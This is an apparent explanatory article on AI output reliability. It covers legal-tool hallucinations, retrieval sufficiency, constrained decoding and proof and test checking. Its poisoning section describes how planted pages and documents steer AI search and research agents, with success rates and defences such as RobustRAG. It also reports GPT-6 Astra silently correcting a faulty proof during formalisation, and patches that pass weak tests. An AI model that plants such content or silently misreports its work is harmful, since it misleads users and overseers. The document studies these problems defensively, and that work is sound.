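| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
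| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI only because it completed so few answers. Among completed answers, the hallucination rates were 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and about 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on more of the questions than any of the three. But it also answered more of them than Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI, both Thomson Reuters products, and their answers weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

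Many errors contradicted the cases that the tools cited. According to Westlaw's tool, the Supreme Court in *Robers v. United States* had treated a lender's receipt of collateral as the return of part of the loan, when the Court had held the opposite. In another answer, the tool attributed the defendant's policy to the court. Its output also had the Nebraska Supreme Court reversing the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do.

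Westlaw's hallucination rate is partly due to the length of its answers. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and a single false statement made the whole answer count as a hallucination. Some of the grading also required judgement. A fourth reviewer re-marked 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

The questions targeted known weaknesses, so the percentages don't estimate how often lawyers met errors in ordinary work. They also apply to old products, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test. Faulty citations also occurred outside law and after 2024. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI search engines cited news sources incorrectly 60% of the time, and Grok did so 94% of the time.

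### When the documents don't contain the answer

Retrieved passages are often on the right topic but lack the answer. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient if the question is which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so a developer can apply the test without knowing the correct answer, but a false document can also pass.

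By this definition, the supplied passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions that Joren and colleagues drew from Musique, a benchmark of questions that require several facts. They also compared how often models abstained with and without documents.

| | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

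Abstaining less is good when the documents supply the answer, and overall accuracy did improve. But when the context was insufficient, the models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context makes a model more confident. This is plausible, but the percentages in the table combine sufficient and insufficient contexts, so we can't tell from them how many questions went from an abstention to a wrong answer.

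Making models refuse to answer whenever the context is insufficient would block many correct answers, because leading models still got 35% to 62% of these questions right. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training or guessed correctly between two options. In other cases, a passage provided one missing fact and the model supplied the rest.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the verdict on the context with the model's own confidence:

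estimated risk of hallucination = σ(b₀ + b₁s + b₂p)

Here s is 1 if a tester judges the context sufficient and 0 if not, p is the model's stated or measured confidence, and σ is the same function as in preference tuning. The developer fits the three weights to earlier answers and chooses the risk above which the system abstains. The share of correct answers among the questions the system answered rose by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. For Gemma on Musique, however, using s with the model's confidence worked no better than using confidence alone.

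They also tried fine-tuning models to abstain. The fine-tuned models often gave more correct answers but still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

### New facts, rare facts and gaps in the index

RAG helps most clearly with facts that are too new or too rare for a model to have learned reliably in training. The lower bound on a pretrained model's errors depends on how many facts appear only once in its training data, whereas a retrieval system needs only one good document that it can find.

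Finding the right document is a large part of the problem. Joren and colleagues tested contexts from FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. People had picked out web pages to support the answers, and a higher share of these contexts was sufficient than in the other two benchmarks. A system in use has to find such pages itself, and its index may not contain them. Ask Practical Law AI searched only guidance written by the company's own lawyers, and Magesh and colleagues attribute its many incomplete answers to this restriction. Users can at least notice such a gap when the system declines to answer.

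Outdated law is harder to notice. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the state supreme court decision that had struck it down. Hallucination rates were slightly higher on questions about particular courts or recent changes, where lawyers most need up-to-date sources, than on general research questions.

When a passage contradicts the model's memory, no fixed rule about which to rely on works every time. A model that always followed the passage could report the result of yesterday's election, but it would also repeat any falsehood published yesterday. Relying only on memory would avoid the falsehood but miss the election result. Checking whether several independent documents agree would help distinguish the two cases, but new and rare facts often appear in few documents.

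### What planted documents can do

An attacker who can write to the index needs very little text to change a model's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports that planting five texts per target question in a database of nearly 2.7 million produced the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) re-examined the attack on 100 questions. Five planted passages changed 90 answers to the one the attacker wanted, and 87 of these changed back when the researchers removed the passages. In most cases a single planted passage was enough to change the answer.

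Other systems give the attacker less control over the answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about building rules. With five planted passages per question, the attacker's value appeared in 22% of answers to one group of questions and 27% of answers to the other. In the first group, the answers cited more than 99% of the planted passages, so the model usually received the false evidence but did not repeat its value. But the correct value was missing from about 60% of the answers in both groups. It is therefore easier for an attacker to keep the correct value from users than to replace it with a particular wrong one.

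On the open web, the attacker also has to get a page retrieved. Guerra and colleagues published one page on each of 56 topics with little reliable coverage, then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Content from the planted page, or at least a link to it, appeared in 31% of responses. Only 26.8% of the responses that used or cited the content carried a warning. Sceptical wording in the question lowered the success rate only slightly, and the rate did not differ much between models. The 31% figure measures how often the planted page reached the user, and some users would not have believed it.

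Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and published ordinary posts about it. Eight of ten AI search platforms cited the posts within seven days. The platforms tend to draw on a small set of sites. On the platform with the most concentrated citations, 20 sites received 70.8% of them. Many of the sites that AI search often cites let new users publish with little or no review.

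Research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, have the same weakness. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) altered one page of user-generated content for each topic. The agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. Search Engine Journal notes that the researchers couldn't ethically attack the research tools in ChatGPT or Gemini, so they measured only how often these tools cite user-generated content. For Gemini, the figure was 12.1%.

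In the best-known case of 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website claiming, as a joke, that he was a champion hot-dog eater. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he reports that OpenAI's and Google's tools then repeated the claim to people who asked. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* says this happened within a day. Checking each claim against its cited source would not have caught the error, because the cited page supported the answers.

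Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in its search engine. According to eWeek, the company says this only clarifies rules it already enforced. There are some signs of enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports a 38% fall in how often AI Overviews cite lists in which a company ranks itself first. When AI answers did cite such a list, 83% left out the company that published it.

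False pages can also cost users money. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots about shopping for 151 brands. Risky sites, such as those that impersonate real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and 9% warned against it.

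### Limiting the damage from a bad document

One defence is to search only sources that strangers can't edit. Zhang and colleagues found that dropping user-generated content blocked their attack but made the reports worse. Lightweight programs that look for anomalies in the retrieved text or the finished report didn't reliably detect the attack. The legal tools already search collections that the publishers control, which makes planting a document much harder, but the tools' error rates show that a model can still misread trusted sources.

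*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a method that limits the influence of each retrieved passage because some may be false. It divides the passages into separate groups and has the model answer the question once from each group. In one version, it then counts how many of these answers contain each keyword, discards the rare keywords, and asks the model for a final answer based on the rest, without showing it the passages.

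Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, puts each in its own group, and keeps keywords that appear in at least three answers. Six of the passages state the correct answer, and the others contain nothing useful. An attacker then adds a false passage, which pushes out one of the six. The correct keyword still appears in five answers, but the attacker's appears in only one, so the system discards it. However persuasive the false passage is, it can add only one to any keyword's count.

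This limit is what makes a guarantee possible. For a question with reference answer a, Xiang and colleagues look for the lowest score that any attack of a given size could cause:

τ = min M(r′, a)

M scores a response against the reference answer, and the minimum covers every response r′ the attacker could cause by adding at most k′ passages. The attacker may know everything about the defence and write anything in those passages. If M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the researchers can prove that τ = 1.

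On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG reached 71% accuracy without an attack and 38% certified accuracy. Ordinary RAG reached 69% without an attack and had no guarantee. So for about a third of the questions, RobustRAG was right without an attack but might fail under one. It did much better than its guarantee against two known kinds of attack, reducing their success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

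The guarantee depends on how many of the retrieved passages are false. Xiang and colleagues focus on the case where one passage in ten is false, and they argue that no method can work from the passages alone unless the useful honest ones outnumber the malicious ones. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later defence with provable guarantees, uses a similar default test, with one false text among the eight retrieved (20%, rounded down).

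That is a reasonable assumption for a well-covered topic in a trusted search engine. It fails for the topics Guerra and colleagues studied if the planted page is the only relevant one. An attacker can also publish many pages cheaply. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a made-up research topic, and the firm produced 13 public posts. One AI search platform cited the firm's material within an hour. If a search returned several such posts and few accurate pages, counting keywords would favour the false answer.

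Separating the passages can also leave no group with enough information to answer a question that depends on facts from two documents. Larger groups reduce this problem but let one false passage spoil more of the evidence. The certificate requires the reference answer, so a developer can calculate certified accuracy on a test set, but a user with a new question can't find out whether the guarantee covers it.

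## Restricting which tokens the model may produce

Constrained decoding enforces rules about the form of an answer by setting the probability of any token that would break them to zero. The model can't write such a token, although it can ignore a document in its prompt.

### From a schema to a list of permitted tokens

The rules usually start as a schema, which lists the fields a record must contain and the type of value each one holds. OpenAI gives an example in JSON, a common text format for data, with one required field called "value" that must hold a number, so `{"value": 42}` is valid.

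Software outside the model converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. It then repeats four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. A parser, which tracks where the text so far stands in the grammar, finds the tokens that could still lead to a complete valid record.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1.
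4. It draws one token according to the new probabilities and adds it to the text.

Leaving aside optional spaces and line breaks, the example runs like this:

| Text so far | Some permitted tokens | A blocked token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `{` and `{"` | `Sure` |
| `{"val` | `ue` and `ue"` | `{` |
| `{"value":` | Digits and the minus sign | `about` |
| `{"value": 42` | Digits, the decimal point and `}` | `,` |

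The comma in the last row would begin a second field, which the schema forbids. In the third row, if the model gives 30% probability to "4", 10% to "7" and 60% to words such as "about", Z is 0.4. Masking raises "4" to 75% and "7" to 25%.

The second step is the hardest to program, because a model's tokens don't match the symbols of a grammar. A token may hold part of a field name, or a quotation mark and a colon together. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) identifies this mismatch as the main source of complexity. OpenAI preprocesses each schema, which can delay the first request by up to a minute, and then reuses the result.

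Some systems use a finite automaton instead of a grammar. An automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads the text. This is enough for the one-field record, but not for brackets nested to unlimited depth, because the automaton would need a separate state for each possible number of open brackets. A grammar can handle them with a rule that refers to itself. OpenAI's example of such nesting is a web page whose components can contain other components.

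*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) showed that the method needs no extra training. But it needs the model's next-token probabilities, which OpenAI didn't give its customers at the time, so they had to wait for OpenAI to build the method into its own service.

### What the 100% covers

In August 2024, OpenAI restricted its model to tokens that fit a given schema, which raised the model's score on a test of complicated schemas from 93%, after training alone, to 100%. An older model, gpt-4-0613, had scored below 40%. The 93% is more informative than the 100%, which is unsurprising because the restriction enforced the same schemas that the test checked. After training aimed at this problem, about one record in 14 was still malformed.

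OpenAI's guarantee excludes refusals, unfinished records and wrong values in valid fields. Software can at least detect a refusal, because it arrives as a separate message. In the blog post *OpenAI*, Willison quotes the company's Ted Sanders, who explains that a record can go unfinished when a confused model gets stuck in a loop and keeps writing valid text. Failures become rarer, but each one takes longer and costs more.

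A schema can also prevent a model from abstaining. In the one-field example, the mask blocks the words "I don't know" even when the model can't determine the number. Unless the model refuses or never finishes, it has to supply a number, so the constraint turns an abstention into a hallucination. Developers can avoid this by permitting an empty value, as OpenAI does in a schema for extracting tasks from meeting notes, where the due date can be null.

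Providers still offered the guarantee in 2026. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes responses as "always valid" for models including Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* repeats the exceptions for refusals and length. But providers support only part of the schema language. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, a schema can't limit the size of a number or the length of a text. A developer can therefore require a number but needs a separate check that it lies between 1 and 10.

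Large schemas are harder to handle. *ExtractBench* (2026) repeated 210 extractions with the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The providers rejected some schemas, and accuracy sometimes fell when they accepted one. None of the outputs was valid for company filings, whose schema has 369 fields. The guarantee is useful only when the provider accepts the schema and the model finishes the record.

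Valid records often contain errors. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models with the schema in the prompt. More than 84% of every model's outputs passed the format test, but no model got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the schema for three of the models changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

### How masking distorts the probabilities

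Masking permits any token that could lead to a valid text, however unlikely the model is to complete such a text. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1. If it continued without a mask, the text would be valid 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. The mask permits both tokens, so the system picks A 90% of the time and then forces the model into a continuation it would rarely have written.

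If the model instead writes freely and invalid answers are discarded, the probability of a valid answer that starts with A is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. B's share of the valid answers is then 0.09/0.099, or 91%.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed this effect in Mixtral-8x7B. When they asked the model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that permits only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, just 30% of the strings ended in 1. Whenever the model started with 0, which it did at least about half the time, the mask forced it to complete 00000.

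Grammar-aligned decoding corrects the distortion by giving each permitted token a weight:

corrected probability ∝ model's probability × c

Here c is the probability that the text will end up valid if the model continues freely after that token. Computing c exactly requires considering every possible continuation, so Park and colleagues estimate it from repeated samples. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts with c = 1 for every permitted token, which is the same as masking. After each sample, it lowers c along the sampled path according to how much probability the mask removed there.

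In the example, assume that every invalid text breaks the grammar at the second token. A single sample through A then lowers A's c to 0.01, which raises B's probability from 10% to 0.1/0.109, or 92%. A later sample through B lowers B's c to 0.9 and brings its probability to the correct 91%. A realistic grammar requires far more samples, and Park and colleagues prove only that the estimates become exact in the limit.

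Discarding invalid answers gives the right probabilities from the start, but in the example it takes about ten attempts to get one valid answer. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) wastes fewer attempts by recording which beginnings have failed and not trying them again.

A faster approach is to predict c. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, labelled each as valid or invalid, and used them to train a small program, SHIM, that estimates c from the candidate token and the parser's current state. On grammars for logical formulas and database queries, SHIM's divergence from the correct probabilities was four to five times lower than masking's. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, whereas ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

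*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model while the mask is active. The other methods restore the model's preferences among valid answers, so they don't help when the model prefers a wrong one.

### Whether a required format harms reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a fixed format. When asked to join the last letters of four names in OpenAI's JSON mode, an earlier feature that didn't enforce a particular schema, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it gave an answer before working it out. On classification tasks, fixed formats often did no harm, and Gemini 1.5 Flash became much better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases.

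Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with the new schema enforcement. The table gives its accuracy, averaged over several prompts.

| | Free text | Format requested | JSON mode | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Joining last letters | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

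On all three tasks, enforcing the schema did at least as well as only requesting a format. This makes it unlikely that masking itself caused the loss in performance, although accuracy varied by several points between prompts.

Kurt wrote the rebuttal *Say What You Mean* for .txt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software. Kurt mainly objected that the formatted and free-text tests had used different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without saying what the tool was or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts. Accuracy was 78% with the constraint and 77% without it on school mathematics, 77% and 73% on last letters, and 44% and 41% on shuffled objects. The last-letter test has only 150 questions, so a gain of 4 points is about six answers. These results are good evidence that the constraint doesn't greatly reduce this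 model's accuracy, but weak evidence that constraints improve accuracy in general.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Across six models with downloadable weights, asking lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the model first answered freely and then formatted the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when asked for a format.

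One of those three, GPT-5.4-nano, had an accuracy of 88.9% on competition mathematics in free text but only 29.5% when Lee and colleagues enforced XML, another data format. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforced JSON caused no such loss, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training for structured output had concentrated on JSON. If so, the training did not carry over to XML, while the mask kept the records valid even though their contents were useless.

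Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that masking doesn't reduce accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the grammar permits the correct answer. If Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the total probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step towards that answer, then

P(correct answer with mask) = P(correct answer without mask) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …)

No Z exceeds 1, so the probability can't fall.

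This is consistent with the distortion result because the two use different baselines. In the example with A and B, masking raises the probability of a valid answer starting with B from 9% to 10%, and of one starting with A from 0.9% to 90%. If the correct answer starts with B, masking is slightly better than a single unconstrained attempt, which usually produces something invalid. It is much worse than retrying until an answer is valid, which would give an answer starting with B 91% of the time.

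Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven models with downloadable weights and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from also giving the software a fact about the answer, such as that it has exactly four letters. They tested this mainly on last-letter tasks, where such facts are easy to supply.

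In a later test, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a grammar lowered accuracy by 25.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B, a noisy 4.4 points on gpt-oss-20b and 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B. Requesting JSON without enforcing it changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. The proof doesn't rule out such losses, because a grammar that covers the reasoning as well as the answer can change the reasoning. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters are especially at risk, because they may need to write out partial results that the schema has no suitable place for.

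Much of the accuracy loss in the 2024 experiments probably came from poor prompts and from having models answer before reasoning. Restricting tokens can still hurt particular models, so a developer has to compare accuracy with and without the restriction on the model they plan to use. They can also leave the reasoning unconstrained. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) does this in a single call by switching the mask on only when the model produces a chosen trigger token.

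### Restricting programs by type

The grammars described so far can ensure that a program has matching brackets, but not that it uses its variables correctly. Many programming languages assign each value a type, such as number or text, and their compilers reject programs that use a value of the wrong type. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) applies this check while the model is writing code in TypeScript.

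Suppose a function must return a number and the model has written `return name`, where `name` holds text. The line would be wrong if it ended there, so the software blocks the semicolon. It permits a dot, because the model could continue with `name.length`, which is a number. At each step, the software must check whether some continuation would have the required type.

This more than halved compilation errors across a range of models that wrote, translated and repaired programs. The programs also worked as intended more often, though types can't guarantee that, since a program that subtracts where it should add uses the same types as a correct one.

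The benefit depends on how closely the constraint matches the programs the developer wants. When the two matched in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), the small model Gemma-2-2B gained more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B. If the constraint leaves out a legitimate feature of the language, it blocks every correct program that uses the feature. The developer never sees this false rejection, because the model writes a different program instead.

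### New inputs and hostile ones

The mask depends only on the grammar and the text written so far. An unfamiliar topic or an instruction hidden in a retrieved page can change the model's probabilities, but the software still sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. If the software has no bugs, every finished record has the right form, however unusual or hostile the input. OpenAI's 93% was an average over the schemas in one test, so it offered no such guarantee.

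An adversary can still influence which valid record the model writes. If a field permits only "approve" and "reject", a prompt injection can't add a third option, but it may turn a rejection into an approval. Restricting a field to a list of real items, such as the columns of a database or the names of existing software packages, rules out invented items, but the model still chooses among the real ones. The list also has to be up to date, because the model can't give a correct answer that is missing from it.

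If an untrusted party writes the schema, that party decides which answers the model can give, so the constraint no longer protects the developer or the user.

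## Checking output by running code, tests and proofs

Constrained decoding can ensure that a field holds a number, but not that the number is correct. For arithmetic, database lookups, programs and mathematical proofs, a developer can often use a tool to check the content too. A model that criticises its own answer may repeat the mistake that produced it, which a calculator has no tendency to do. How much a user can conclude when a tool accepts an output depends on the tool.

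| Tool | What acceptance establishes | What the user has to trust | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator or database query | The result is right for this calculation or query | The tool and its data | Whether it was the right calculation or query |
| Compiler | The program follows the language's rules | The compiler | What the program does |
| Finite test suite | The program gives the expected results on certain inputs | The expected results and the machine that runs the tests | All other inputs |
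| Proof checker | The statement follows from the axioms | The checker, the axioms and the machine | Whether the statement is the intended one |

If a model writes that 17 chairs at $23.40 each cost $429.62 with 8% sales tax, a calculator can confirm the arithmetic but not the tax rate. A database query could supply the rate, but the user relies on the database being current and the query naming the right town. The model often writes the query itself, and if the query counts orders when the user wanted the number of customers, the database will still return a correct count of orders.

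Suppose a program needs a function that returns the larger of two non-negative whole numbers. A compiler accepts any function that takes two numbers and returns one, including one that returns the smaller. A test suite that expects 5 for the pair (2, 5) and 9 for (1, 9) rejects that function but accepts one that always returns the second number. Adding the pair (7, 3) exposes this mistake, though other wrong functions still pass. Testing every case is impractical because there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of 32-bit numbers, which would take more than 580 years to check at a billion tests a second.

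Random tests can give a statistical guarantee instead. If a program fails on a fraction q of the inputs it receives in use, the probability that it passes n tests drawn independently from those inputs is (1 − q)ⁿ. A program that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 such tests and a 5% chance of passing 300. The guarantee no longer holds if the input distribution shifts, because the tests were drawn from the old one. Most test suites aren't random samples, since programmers test the cases they think of.

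A proof can cover every pair of numbers, but only for the property it states. Suppose a developer wants a function that returns the larger of two non-negative numbers, a and b. If the developer asks only for a proof that the result is at least as large as each number, a function that returns a + b also qualifies. The developer also has to require that the result equals one of the two numbers, which rules out every function except the right one.

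### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. One of the most widely used, Lean, is also a programming language. It treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a value of that type. Here is a complete proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P":

`theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

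The statement is everything before `:=`. It takes two propositions, P and Q, and a proof h of "P and Q", and gives "Q and P" as the result to be proved. The proof is a pair made from the second half of h, which proves Q, and the first half, which proves P. If a model wrote the halves in the other order, the pair would have the type "P and Q", and Lean would reject it.

Lean's kernel makes this comparison. Lecture notes from MIT describe it as the only part of Lean that users have to trust, and call everything else, including code from language models, "untrusted search". A model can try thousands of bad ideas while looking for a proof, because the kernel checks only the finished one. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) notes that once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters.

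Langley also explains why so few programmers used proofs in the past. The team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. Language models can now do much of that work, and their unreliability matters less for proofs than for almost any other task.

A proof can still rest on assumptions that a reader might miss. In Lean, the keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and anyone can declare a new axiom. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem uses, so both are easy to find.

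The kernel can have bugs too, and in 2026 AI agents became good at finding them. The most serious bugs let the kernel accept a proof of something false. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), reports that in response Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command rechecks a project with all of them. The developers have a proof that one of these, con-leche, is consistent, meaning that it can't accept a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent.

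A bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still cause errors. The developers therefore translated con-leche into Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. This follows the principle in Han's calculations that repeated checks help most when they fail for different reasons.

Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner, who created con-leche, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

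### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks a proof against the statement in the file, so it can't detect that the statement is wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example. Someone who wants to state Fermat's Last Theorem might write that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false.

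Lean accepts the statement as well formed, although nobody can prove it. The same line of arithmetic proves its negation, and the kernel will accept that proof. A reader who saw only that the file compiled and contained a disproof of something named FermatsLastTheorem might think that the real theorem had been disproved.

Mistakes that make a statement too easy are harder to notice, because the proof succeeds as expected. Suppose a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem requires a, b and c to be positive but mistakenly adds the condition that c is no larger than a. Then aⁿ is at least as large as cⁿ, so aⁿ + bⁿ must be larger than cⁿ. The theorem now has a two-line proof, but it leaves out the only case in which a solution could exist, where c is larger than a.

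Verified software has the same specification gap. Slides from Lean (2026) describe an AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The converted version passed zlib's test suite. The AI then proved that compressing any data and decompressing the result returns the original at every compression level, if the data fits within the output limit. No finite set of tests could establish this for every file. But a "compressor" that copied its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so developers still need to test that compressed files are smaller and that other programs can read them.

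### What the 2026 proofs establish

OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematics problems on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, as Xena notes.

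We would expect this if Lean catches such errors, but it is weak evidence because all three withdrawals came from one mistake. A mistake placed at random would have been in a manuscript without code about 55% of the time.

The classification of finite simple groups is a better test. It lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 deviations from the published proofs were "noteworthy". The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which *The Classification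 of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes an alternative route. The theorem still held, but the problems had remained in print despite decades of expert reading.

That history also weakens an objection to machine-made proofs. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that large numbers of unread proofs use up their limited attention. They are right that a kernel's approval doesn't help anyone understand the proof, but the kernel did better than the readers at checking whether each step was correct.

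Readers still have to determine what the code proves. Xena counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and found that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%. Four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

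Some formal statements are much easier to check than others. In OpenAI's result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the statement takes nine lines and uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. Axiom's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof worked. If one wrongly left out a real group, the theorem would be false and should have no proof. But a definition that let in too much would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof doesn't rule out that error.

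Someone also has to run the check, which can take more memory than their computer has. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own computer ran out of memory. The author made no claims about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

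A correct formal statement and proof don't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a faulty written proof into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The model silently replaced this with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the Lean proof compiled.

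Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. At one step, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the Lean code uses five, which gives a weaker bound. This doesn't cast doubt on the main theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the stronger bound elsewhere can't rely on Lean having checked it.

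### How often tests misjudge programs

Most programs have no formal statement to prove, so developers rely on tests. Researchers can measure how reliable tests are by re-examining the programs that passed them in coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and writes a patch, which the benchmark checks by running tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, the reference patch.

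Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-ABS* that one in five accepted patches was wrong. They first added tests for relevant lines of code that the original tests had never run. They then had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and generated new tests to reject those patches. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests.

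One task required code to convert passwords to text before passing them to another program. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. Those patches would have failed on a password stored as a number.

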